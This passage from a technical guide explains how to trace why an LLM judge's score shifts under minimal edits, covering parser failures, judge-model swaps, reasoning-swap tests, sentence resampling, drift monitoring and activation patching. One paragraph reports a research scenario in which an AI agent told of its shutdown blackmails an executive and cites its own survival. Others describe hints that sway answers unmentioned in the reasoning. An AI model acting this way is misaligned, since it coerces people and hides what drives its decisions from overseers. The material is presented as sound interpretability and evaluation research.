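The tester looks for the first stage whose output differs by more than the edit requires. Here the prompts and token lists differ only by the full stop, which rules out the template and the tokenizer. In other tests, software that trims long articles to a fixed length may cut in a different place after an edit, and software that strips trailing spaces may remove the edit, so both runs receive the same prompt.

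The first unexplained difference in the log is in the reasoning, where "match" has become "agree with". A judge that samples its output rarely writes the same reasoning twice, so a difference there means little unless it is larger than the differences between reruns. The reasoning reaches the same conclusion in both runs, and both replies give a 4. The fault comes later, in the parser, which takes the last digit of the reply and so reads "4/5" as 5.

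### Replaying a step

Putting the original reply into the edited run returns the stored rating to 4. This had to happen, because the parser receives only the reply. To test the parser, the tester runs a different one on both replies. If the new parser stores a 4 for both, the shift depended on the old parser's rule.

Replaying the original reasoning is more informative. The tester gives the judge the edited prompt and that reasoning, and asks only for the rating. The rating may not return to its old value, because the judge still reads the edited text.

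The parser is a sensible stage to check first, because replaying it on saved replies needs no new calls to the judge. How often parsing causes problems varies greatly between systems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, re-parsed the replies from 486,620 grading calls to one judge. Fewer than 0.01% of the calls about open-ended questions needed the more tolerant back-up parser, so parsing could hardly explain a shift there. In *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical images, a strict parser rejected between 7.8% and 21.0% of the models' answers, depending on the task. Most of the rejected answers were complete but lacked the required tags. *MedVision* recovered them with a second language model that was given only the text of the reply, without the image or the correct answer, so it could not favour correct answers.

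The tester needs to know how often parsing failed in each run, because an edit can change that rate. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) had models reply either in codes or in written labels. On one dataset, 13.97% of Llama's observations included an invalid reply with codes and 8.16% with labels. On another dataset, codes caused fewer failures than labels. Qwen's rate never exceeded 0.10%.

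How the software handles unreadable replies also affects the average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to recover such replies and scores those it can't recover as 0.0. If readable replies average 0.8 and an edit makes another 5% of replies unreadable, this rule alone lowers the average by 0.04. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned valid but empty JSON, which is harder to notice than an unreadable reply because it raises no error.

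Missing logs can make a large result impossible to interpret. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When the small judge Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the opening round and the final verdict. However, the software stored "A" whenever it couldn't read an opening verdict, and it saved neither the raw replies nor a record of these failures. Some of the gain may have come from replacing default answers with real ones. Yang and colleagues don't attribute the gain to the debate, and they recommend saving raw replies, parser status and every intermediate verdict.

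### A prompt change that broke the format

A fall in scores can reflect both worse content and a broken format. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study by Zhu from ICLR 2026, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Zhu changed the prompts of the models that wrote the texts, and judges then scored the results. The task required an output in three sections, which one version of the prompt stated explicitly and another left implicit. Models from three providers each judged outputs from the other two, giving six judge-writer pairs with eight judgments each.

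With the less explicit prompt, format failures rose from 8 of 48 judgments to 34 of 48, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. How much of this 4.94-point drop came from format failures depends on how many points each one lost. If every output with a format failure scored 0, the remaining outputs averaged 7.69 × 48/40 = 9.2 under the more explicit prompt and 2.75 × 48/14 = 9.4 under the less explicit one, so format failures would explain the whole drop. But if the rubric's five dimensions are worth two points each and a format failure loses only the points for structure, the 26 extra failures explain 26 × 2/48 = 1.1 points, or about a fifth of the drop.

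Format failures are a more likely explanation for most of the drop in scores than the general decline in instruction following that Zhu infers. Zhu reports that failures became more common on all five dimensions, but this would also happen if the judges gave badly structured outputs zero on everything. In one combination where all eight outputs failed on format, the mean score was exactly 0.0. The scores of the well-formatted outputs alone would show whether instruction following also declined more generally.

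The count of format failures is uncertain because it comes from the judges' ratings, not from a program that looks for three sections. Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge's prompt. With the original version, all eight failed on format and the mean score was 0.0. With the two later versions, none failed and the means were 8.0 and 10.0. Changing only the judge's prompt therefore moved the mean score across the entire scale. If the original version was also used for the main results, these eight judgments account for almost a quarter of the 34 failures.

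The sample is also small. Two judges evaluated each provider's outputs, and if both read the same eight outputs, the 48 judgments cover only 24 different ones.

*The Format Tax* (2026) separates format from quality in written work by stripping the markup from each response and having the judge score both versions. If the plain version scores higher, the judge was penalising the markup. If the scores are similar, the writing itself got worse. A tester should also check whether a reply hit its length limit. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that cut-off responses received low scores from a judge and often contained no answer that a parser could extract, so a tester can mistake the effect of a length limit for a lack of ability.

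### Replacing the judge model

A score can also change when every text and prompt stays the same but the evaluator runs on a new model. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such replacements on four datasets of judgments, comparing Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax, a commercial model. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B. No MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before.

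Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with fixed prompts and settings. The results below are for the main pool of proposals and are given in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

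| Replacement | Change in mean score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

The Mistral result is the most serious because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which makes choosing the top 30% largely arbitrary. The 59% also includes ordinary noise. When Zhang and Yang ran each version twice, they found that replacing Mistral changed only 14 percentage points more of the selection than rerunning it did. For Gemma, the difference was 35 points, so replacing the judge affected Gemma's selection more, even though its mean barely changed.

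Zhang and Yang traced the Mistral failure by elimination. All 252 replies they examined parsed correctly, so the parser wasn't the cause. The written justifications differed from proposal to proposal, so the judge wasn't producing a stock reply. When a separate prompt asked only for a list of defects, the new version listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The judge could apparently still tell good proposals from bad, and Zhang and Yang conclude that it failed to turn this assessment into a number. But the defect lists came from separate runs, so they don't prove that the judge made the same assessment when scoring. Giving the judge a saved defect list and asking only for a score would be a more direct test.

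The failure also depended on the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, but didn't affect the old version. Restoring the old version removes the failure and changing the prompt partly removes it, so neither is the sole cause. On code reviews, the new version still distinguished good work from bad.

The gaps between versions might also exist because the newer model has more information about the proposals. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same packet of facts about each proposal. The packets reduced the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD on average, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.14 SD or more. Packets of irrelevant facts had at least as large an effect, which suggests that the judges reacted to the presence of a packet rather than its contents.

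Before replacing a judge, Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a fixed set of texts of known quality, called *anchors*, with both versions. This takes about 200 calls, and the response depends on what changed:

| Result on the anchors | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| More than half the scores are identical, or flawed and sound texts get nearly the same scores | Don't use the new judge |
| The order of the texts changes more than it does between reruns | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
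| The order holds but more than 10% of texts cross the pass mark | Convert the scores with a formula fitted to the anchors |

They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the numbers are a starting point. The anchors also have to resemble the texts the judge will score. Gemma's change on the anchors was almost three times its change on the main pool.

How much a change of judge matters also depends on how the scores are used. *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge and kept everything else the same. The two judges agreed on 80.6% to 92.1% of individual answers, depending on the system under test. Absolute scores changed more than the benchmark's main ranking did. If an evaluator contains several language models, the tester can replace them one at a time. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which measures how rewording a problem affects a model's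 answers, repeats its test with different models writing the new wordings, checking them and judging the answers.

### The crossed test for judges that reason in writing

When a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a rating, an edit to the input can change the rating directly or by changing the reasoning. The *crossed test* separates these effects by giving the judge the original input with the reasoning saved from the edited input, and vice versa. The judge then produces only the rating.

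Suppose that changing 12 to 21 in the fire summary lowers a judge's expected rating from 4.0 to 2.8, and that the four combinations give these ratings:

| | Reasoning from the original run | Reasoning from the edited run |
|---|---|---|
| Original input (12) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Edited input (21) | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Write Y(x, c) for the expected rating given input x and reasoning c, and mark the versions from the edited run with a dash. The two effects are

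direct effect = Y(x′, c) − Y(x, c) = 3.8 − 4.0 = −0.2,

indirect effect = Y(x, c′) − Y(x, c) = 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0.

They add up to the full shift of −1.2, so the reasoning accounts for about 83% of it. In the mixed runs, the judge lowers its rating by a full point when the reasoning says a number is wrong, even if the summary is correct. The rating hardly changes when the summary contains the wrong number but the reasoning says the figures match.

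The two effects don't always add up to the total shift. If both mixed runs had given 3.9, each route alone would have produced a shift of −0.1, and the other −1.0 would have appeared only when the edited input and the edited reasoning were combined. Restoring either the original input or the original reasoning would then remove most of the shift, so assigning a percentage of it to the reasoning alone would make no sense.

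The saved reasoning has to stop before it states or implies a rating. If it ends with "so this deserves a 3", the judge will probably copy the number, and the test will show only that the judge copied it. Since reasoning varies between runs, the tester should repeat the test with several samples from each input and average the results. Swapping the reasoning between two runs on the original input gives a noise floor for the test.

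In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used the same two formulas on models that answer multiple-choice questions. They added a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and selected cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. By their count, in at least 80% of these cases the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") never mentioned the hint. Many researchers take such an omission as a sign that the reasoning has nothing to do with the real decision.

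The crossed test suggests otherwise. With the professor's hint, giving the model the reasoning from the hinted run raised the probability of the suggested answer even with the hint removed. This held for all three small models and all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the three sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. When the hint was metadata that revealed the answer, the direct effect usually dominated. Because the split between the two effects varies by model and type of hint, a tester can't assume that the 83% in the fire example applies to another judge, or even to another edit.

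The evidence that the reasoning carried the hint *silently* has a weakness. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to check whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found. They repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but they don't report doing this for the crossed test, so some of the reasoning in that test may have mentioned the hint. The evidence that the reasoning affected the answer doesn't depend on whether it did.

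### Resampling from a chosen sentence

The crossed test treats the reasoning as one block. To find which sentence mattered, a tester can cut the reasoning off after a chosen sentence, have the judge continue from there many times, and record the ratings. The tester then repeats this with the next sentence included. A large change between the two sets of ratings shows that the added sentence affected the ratings.

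Suppose the fire judge gives the summary with the wrong number an average rating of 2.8 when it reasons from the start. In one run it writes "The casualty figure matches the article", and the ratings from continuations that begin after that sentence average 3.9. The judge usually catches the error but rarely does after writing this sentence, so the tester now knows that this run went wrong there.

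Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this idea into a measurement. At each sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it. Many of the continuations from before S begin with a sentence that means the same as S, and these reveal little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore kept only those that begin with a sentence of different meaning, as measured by a program that compares sentences. The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

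importance(S) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)].

The sum runs over the possible answers a. q(a) is the probability of each answer when S is present, and p(a) is its probability when a different sentence takes its place. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. It doesn't show whether S raises or lowers a judge's ratings, so for a judge the difference between average ratings is often more useful.

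A sentence's effect on later reasoning shows up only if the model is allowed to finish. Bogdan and colleagues also tried stopping the model after each sentence and forcing an immediate answer, and by that measure sentences containing calculations were the most important. When the model could continue, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more. For example, a fire judge that writes "I will check each number against the article" would give the same rating immediately before and after this sentence, because it has found nothing yet, but the sentence makes it more likely to find the error later.

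These findings come from 20 pieces of reasoning by one model on 10 difficult maths problems, so they don't establish which sentences matter to a judge. The method also requires many continuations, about 14,400 for a piece of reasoning of average length (144 sentences). A judge that writes five sentences before its rating would need only 500.

If the tester removes a sentence from the model's reasoning, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later, which makes the sentence look less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and only then measured the effect of removing it.

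They also found that sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another run, changed the outcome less than replacements the model itself produced at that point. The crossed test may have a similar problem, because it pairs reasoning with an input that didn't produce it. If the mismatch leads the judge to ignore the reasoning, the test would understate the reasoning's effect.

### Why the reasoning may not name the cause

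The judge's explanation can suggest possible causes, but it can't replace these tests, because it may include a reason that had no effect on the verdict or leave out one that did.

Macar and colleagues found a case where a model's stated reason had little effect on its decision. In their scenario, an AI agent learns that its employer plans to shut it down, and in some runs it blackmails an executive. The agent sometimes wrote that its own survival came first. Removing every such statement hardly changed how often it chose blackmail, while removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

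They also studied how a hint can affect an answer when the reasoning never mentions it. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint raised the rate of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each one chose reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, together with the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The more sentences the model received, the more often it gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, so there was no single false statement for a reader to find.

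A similar test by Macar and colleagues comes closer to a minimal pair for evaluators. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant, and the researchers changed only the name and matching email address to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Previous research had found that models almost never mention such characteristics in their reasoning, but the names changed how often the model made certain ordinary remarks, such as that the applicant was overqualified. In a regression, these remarks accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, averaged over eight résumés. That figure is a correlation and does not come from swapping reasoning between runs. The researchers had chosen the eight résumés because the model's decisions on them varied, and the result was statistically significant for only five of them.

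A tester can therefore compare the judge's explanations as well as its other outputs. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changes the labels attached to summaries but not the summaries themselves, and requires the judge's ranking and explanation to stay the same. If a new label leads the judge to praise the same summary for different qualities, at least one of the explanations isn't based on the text alone.

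### Tracing through an API

Testers can reach many evaluators only through a company's API, which accepts a prompt and returns a reply. They can still save the prompts and replies, rerun the parser on the saved replies, and test other versions of the prompt or model. If the service returns the reasoning and lets testers supply the beginning of a reply, they can also run the crossed test and resampling. If it returns the reasoning but doesn't let them start the reply, they can paste saved reasoning into a new prompt and ask for a rating. This is a weaker test, because the judge may treat the pasted text as someone else's opinion. If the service hides the reasoning, testers can't tell how much of a shift passed through it.

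A model accessed through an API can also change without notice, possibly between the original and the edited run. A basic precaution is to log the model's identity and the scores for every run. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation, records the time, the judge, the mean and median scores, the share of low scores and the number of items, and compares each run with earlier ones. These records can show that something changed, but not whether the judge changed or the texts got worse. Zhang and Yang note that a fixed version name doesn't guarantee a fixed model.

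*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors, which are texts that people have already scored, to distinguish a change in the judge from a decline in the quality of the texts it scores. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals between its normal tasks. The anchors and their human scores stay fixed, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

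Checking for such a movement after every new score creates many chances for a false alarm. Li found that a common method, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores, raised an alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. The alternative works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged and more than 1 if the scores drift in the direction of the bet. If the judge is unchanged, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every score and raise an alarm at 20 without the false-alarm rate exceeding 5%. To watch for both higher and lower scores on several criteria, the method places a separate bet on each direction for each criterion and raises the threshold, which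 would be 40 for a single criterion.

A second set of bets tracks the scores on new texts. If only these bets raise an alarm, the method attributes the shift to the texts. If the bets on the anchors also raise an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of items afterwards, it attributes the shift to the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 trials. When he gave the judge a stricter prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 trials on one dataset and all 240 on another. The errors can occur when the bets on new texts reach their threshold well before the bets on the anchors do, so the judge has to rescore anchors often enough for the anchor bets to reach theirs in time.

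The change of model caused a shift of only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method can detect fairly small shifts, although an unannounced update could cause an even smaller one. An alarm from the anchors doesn't show whether the model, its settings or the judge's prompt changed, but the tester can rule out the prompt by checking their own logs. Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of a change's size. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scores fell by 0.45 SD on 48 anchors but by 0.73 SD on the main pool, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of the pool.

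## Locating the reaction inside the model by activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. When the two runs use a minimal pair of inputs, it can show where in an evaluator a changed number starts to affect the rating. The tester must be able to read and overwrite the model's activations, so the method works on judges and reward models the tester can run, but not on those available only through an ordinary API.

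### The procedure

The tester starts with a minimal pair on which the judge's output differs by more than the noise floor, and chooses one measure of that output, such as the logit difference between two ratings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three kinds of run, the last of which the tester repeats many times:

1. Run the judge on the original input, store its activations at every layer and token position, and record the output.
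2. Run the judge on the edited input and record the output.
3. Run the judge on the edited input again, but at one layer and position overwrite the activation with the one stored from the original run. Let the model calculate everything after that point as usual, and record the output.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position of interest.

The *normalised effect* of a patch is the share of the difference between the original and edited runs that it recovers:

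effect = (patched − edited) / (original − edited).

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it brought the output all the way back to the original. When the number in the fire summary changes from 12 to 21, the logit difference between the ratings "4" and "2" falls from 2.40 to −1.10. If restoring one activation raises it to 1.70, the effect is

(1.70 − (−1.10)) / (2.40 − (−1.10)) = 2.80 / 3.50 = 0.80.

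*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the effect can also be below 0 or above 1. For example, a patch that lowered the logit difference further, to −1.80, would have an effect of −0.2.

The invented results below come from restoring the residual stream at two positions in a judge with 32 layers.

| Restored after layer | Effect at the changed number | Effect at the last position |
|---|---|---|
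| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the early layers, almost all the information about the edit is still at the number's position, so restoring that position almost undoes the edit's effect. By layer 10, later positions also hold some of this information, and restoring the number's position doesn't remove it from them. Between layers 10 and 20, most of the information reaches the last position, so those are the layers to examine more closely. The two effects in each row needn't add up to 1, because positions between the number and the last position may hold part of the information.

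The bottom row would look the same for any judge that replies with its rating alone, so it isn't evidence of how this judge works. The rating depends only on the vector at the last position after the last layer. Restoring that vector therefore always gives an effect of 1.00, and restoring any other position at that depth has no effect.

Real models can show a similar pattern. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how language models respond to drug names, applied activation patching to Meditron3, a medical model. Patching had its largest effect at layer 4 for the last token of the drug name and at layer 25 for the last token of the prompt.

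Some results are known in advance and can be used to check the code. In the fire example, the article comes before the summary, and attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. Every activation before the changed number is therefore the same in both runs, so patching there should have no effect. Restoring the residual stream at every position of a layer should give an effect of exactly 1, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the original run.

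Positions after the edit can matter even if their text is unchanged. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document and examined whether it added a citation. The question was identical in both runs, but patching the activation at a country's name in the question could restore or break the citation. The activation there already held information about whether the document had mentioned the same country.

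If the judge writes out its reasoning before the rating, the two runs soon contain different text. The tester can append the same saved reasoning to both inputs and measure the output just before the rating. The patches then trace only the direct effect of the edit, so the tester must first use the crossed test to confirm that this effect is large enough to be worth tracing.

### Edits that barely change the output

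The missing full stop is much harder to trace than the wrong number. It lowered the expected rating from 4.00 to 3.90, so the denominator of the effect is only 0.10. Suppose a patch brings the expected rating to 3.95, which is an effect of 0.5. If that measurement is off by 0.03, the true effect could be 0.2 or 0.8. The wrong number lowered the expected rating by 1.30, so the same error would change its effect by only about 0.02.

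Errors of this size are realistic because BF16 can store raw scores near 20 only in steps of 0.125. Calculating in 32 bits helps, but making the set-up repeatable doesn't, because every run then rounds the same way.

Patching also needs a measure that the input change shifts. Deleting the full stop left the logit difference between "4" and "2" at 2.40, so calculating the effect of patching from it would mean dividing by zero. The difference between "5" and "3" fell from 0.51 to 0.00, which gives a usable denominator. To avoid choosing a measure because it gives an attractive result, the tester can select the two ratings on one set of input pairs and run the patching on another.

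Vasava and Jiang dropped pairs whose expected rating moved by less than 0.05. This kept 25% to 40% of the pairs with language errors and 50% to 70% of the pairs with content errors. For a pair at the threshold, a measurement error of 0.03 would still move the effect by 0.6, so a few pairs can produce extreme values. They therefore discarded the highest 10% and lowest 10% of effects at each layer and position, and averaged the rest. Another remedy is to divide the sum of the numerators over all pairs by the sum of the denominators, which works if the edit moves most ratings in the same direction.

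Such a filter also limits the results to pairs on which the judge reacted. If a judge gives the summary with 21 injured the same rating as the original, there is no difference to restore, so patching can't show why the judge missed the error.

### Which part of the model to patch

The residual stream at one position holds everything the model has calculated there so far. Patching it gives the largest effects and needs the fewest runs, but it shows only where the information is, not which part of the model put it there. In the invented table, restoring the last position after layer 20 recovers 93% of the difference, although the judge may have compared the two numbers several layers earlier.

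Patching what a single layer adds to the residual stream helps locate the reaction more precisely. A large effect from patching an attention output at the last position suggests that the layer brought relevant information there, while a large effect from patching an MLP output suggests that the layer transformed information already present at that position. Attention in each layer is split into *heads*, which work in parallel and each read from earlier positions in their own way. Themis and Prometheus each have 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. Patching a single head usually has a small effect, so measuring it takes more pairs and more runs.

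Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching the residual stream first to find which layers and positions matter, then patching smaller parts of the model. Path patching, which tests the connection between two components, follows.

If no single layer has a clear effect, the tester can restore several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared these "sliding windows" with the sum of the effects of the same layers patched one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. One possible reason is that the layers do something together that none does alone. Another is that a window stops edited information from re-entering between the restored layers. In either case, the tester can attribute the effect only to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre. Zhang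 and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

### Logit difference or probability

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because probability can miss components that work against the original answer. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Two attention heads were already known to push the model away from the right name. In the edited run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which didn't stand out from the effects of patching other heads. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and using it revealed both heads.

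The same limit applies in the fire example, where the probability of "4" is 0.55 in the original run and 0.15 in the edited run. A patch can't lower that probability below 0, so its effect can't be less than (0 − 0.15) / (0.55 − 0.15), or about −0.38, however strongly the component acts against that rating.

Probability also distorts positive effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's raw score (logit) can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are an almost linear function of that stream, so equal contributions tend to produce equal changes in the logit difference.

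However, a patch that only damages the model can also produce a positive effect. Suppose a patch makes the fire judge give all five ratings equal probability. The logit difference between "4" and "2" becomes 0, and the effect is 1.10 / 3.50, or 0.31, although the patch has restored nothing. The tester can detect this by recording the probabilities of all five ratings, which would each be 0.2.

A logit difference can also rise either because the first logit went up or because the second went down. Van Dort and Heuss compared the token that opens a citation with the full stop that ends the sentence, and couldn't always tell whether a component raised the citation token's logit or lowered the full stop's. With ratings, looking at the two logits separately gives some indication, though adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output.

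The expected rating is a reasonable second measure for judges because it changes when probability moves between any two of the five ratings. Vasava and Jiang used it for patches at and just after the error, where mismatched tokens left them with fewer usable pairs, and used the logit difference at the last position. Because the expected rating is computed from probabilities, it changes little when the judge already puts nearly all its probability on one rating. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, which takes almost no extra computation once the runs are done, and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree.

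A reward model has no rating tokens to choose between. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for tracing reward models, measures the change in the reward itself. Many reward models calculate it from the final vector h as

r = w · h + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights and b a constant. The reward, like the logit difference, is therefore almost linear in what the components add. Nadaf patches between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Such answers usually differ in many ways at once, so a minimal pair gives a result that is easier to interpret.

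### Real edits or added noise

Some influential early experiments added random noise to the vectors of the important words, instead of changing the words, and then restored activations from the run without noise. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones of the same token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effects in the MLP layers were 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with word replacement, so the two methods could lead to different conclusions about where the model looks up a fact.

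The behavior of the heads that copy a name in the "John and Mary" sentences may explain why. On ordinary sentences, these heads directed 58% of their attention to the right name. After a real replacement, they behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged. After noise was added, they split their attention between the names, with 26% going to one and 21% to the other. The noise had disrupted the heads' normal operation as well as hiding a name. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend real replacements wherever possible, but call their evidence for this explanation tentative.

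Minimal pairs already provide real edits to use for patching, so noise is a fallback for cases where no replacement has the right number of tokens. Adding noise to "12" shows where the judge depends on the number, whereas changing it to "21" shows where the judge responds to a wrong number.

A patched run combines activations from two different texts, so it may be unnatural even when the edits are real. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including activation patching, often produce internal states unlike those the model reaches on ordinary input. A patch could then restore the rating through a route the judge never normally uses.

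Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units later in the model being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only with a method that searches for a direction that changes the answer. That search has more opportunity to find an unnatural route than copying an activation does. The low figures are reassuring for ordinary patching but not conclusive, because their test often missed routes in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

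The choice of which word to change also affects which components are found. In the "John and Mary" sentences, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name-copying heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". In the fire example, the tester can change 12 to 21 in either the summary or the article, and either edit makes the two disagree. Components that respond to both edits are more likely to be involved in comparing the texts than components that respond to only one.

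Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching finds only components that process the difference between the two inputs. Both versions of the fire summary have a two-digit casualty figure in the same place. Components that detect that it is a casualty figure may therefore be essential to the comparison and still have no effect when patched.

### Restoring and inserting

The procedure so far *restores* original activations in the edited run, which many papers call denoising. The tester can also *insert* edited activations into the original run (noising). For this direction, the normalised effect is

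effect = (original − patched) / (original − edited),

so that 1 means that the inserted activation alone reproduces the whole shift. Restoring tests whether an activation is enough to bring back the original output, and inserting tests whether the original output depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the answers can be very different.

Suppose components A and B each signal whether the number in the summary matches the article. Both signal a match in the original run and a mismatch in the edited run. The table shows the effect of patching only A under two possible rules for combining the signals.

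| Rule | Restore A in the edited run | Insert A into the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers "4" if either component signals a match | Effect 1 | Effect 0 |
| The judge prefers "4" only if both signal a match | Effect 0 | Effect 1 |

Under the first rule, the components are redundant. Restoring A alone brings back the "4", but inserting the edited version of A has no effect because B still signals a match. Under the second rule, both components are needed. Restoring A has no effect while B signals a mismatch, but inserting the edited version of A alone lowers the rating. In both cases, a tester who patched only in the direction that has no effect would wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

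The two cases are easy to confuse in an evaluator because the second rule also describes two redundant alarms, either of which can lower the rating on its own. An evaluator with several ways of catching a wrong number would therefore show small effects when the tester restores them one at a time and large effects when the tester inserts them. Whether components are redundant depends on whether we are explaining the high rating or the low one.

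Real components are rarely so clear-cut. Van Dort and Heuss found that inserting the altered output of one attention head removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. They concluded that several conditions must all hold before the model adds a citation. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for the relation between a word and a broader category it belongs to. Adding certain internal features could make a classifier detect the relation, but removing them had little effect, which suggests the model stores the relation in several places.

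Some components also become active only when another is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups replaced about 70% of the disabled component's contribution. If the same happened in a judge, inserting an edited activation would show only about 30% of what the component normally contributes.

Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring, so the choice of direction is the main point on which later work has added to their advice. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two directions measure different quantities. The gap between them is the *interaction*, which is the extent to which a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

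interaction = original − restored − inserted + edited.

Here "restored" and "inserted" are the outputs of the two patched runs. In the fire example, suppose that restoring a component gives a logit difference of 1.70 and inserting its edited version gives 1.00. The interaction is 2.40 − 1.70 − 1.00 − 1.10 = −1.40. Restoring raised the output by 2.80, but inserting lowered it by only 1.40. The component therefore has a smaller effect when the rest of the model is in its original state, a pattern that redundancy would produce.

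Restoring a head's original activation can have a much larger effect than inserting its edited one. On 1,000 pairs of "John and Mary" sentences, in which the edit replaced all the names, restoring one head of GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Inserting that head's edited activation lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, and the head ranked twelfth by this measure.

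Small edits tend to reduce the gap, because the interaction shrinks as the activations in the two runs become more alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each method. When the edit changed one word from singular to plural, the two rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996, where 1 means an identical order. For the sentences with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These results favour minimal pairs, but a small edit to the text doesn't guarantee that the rankings will agree closely. The correlation was 0.603 on a test of gender bias whose pairs are also close. Changing a "4" to a "2" may change many activations in the later layers of a judge, so at least the components with the largest effects are worth inserting as well as restoring.

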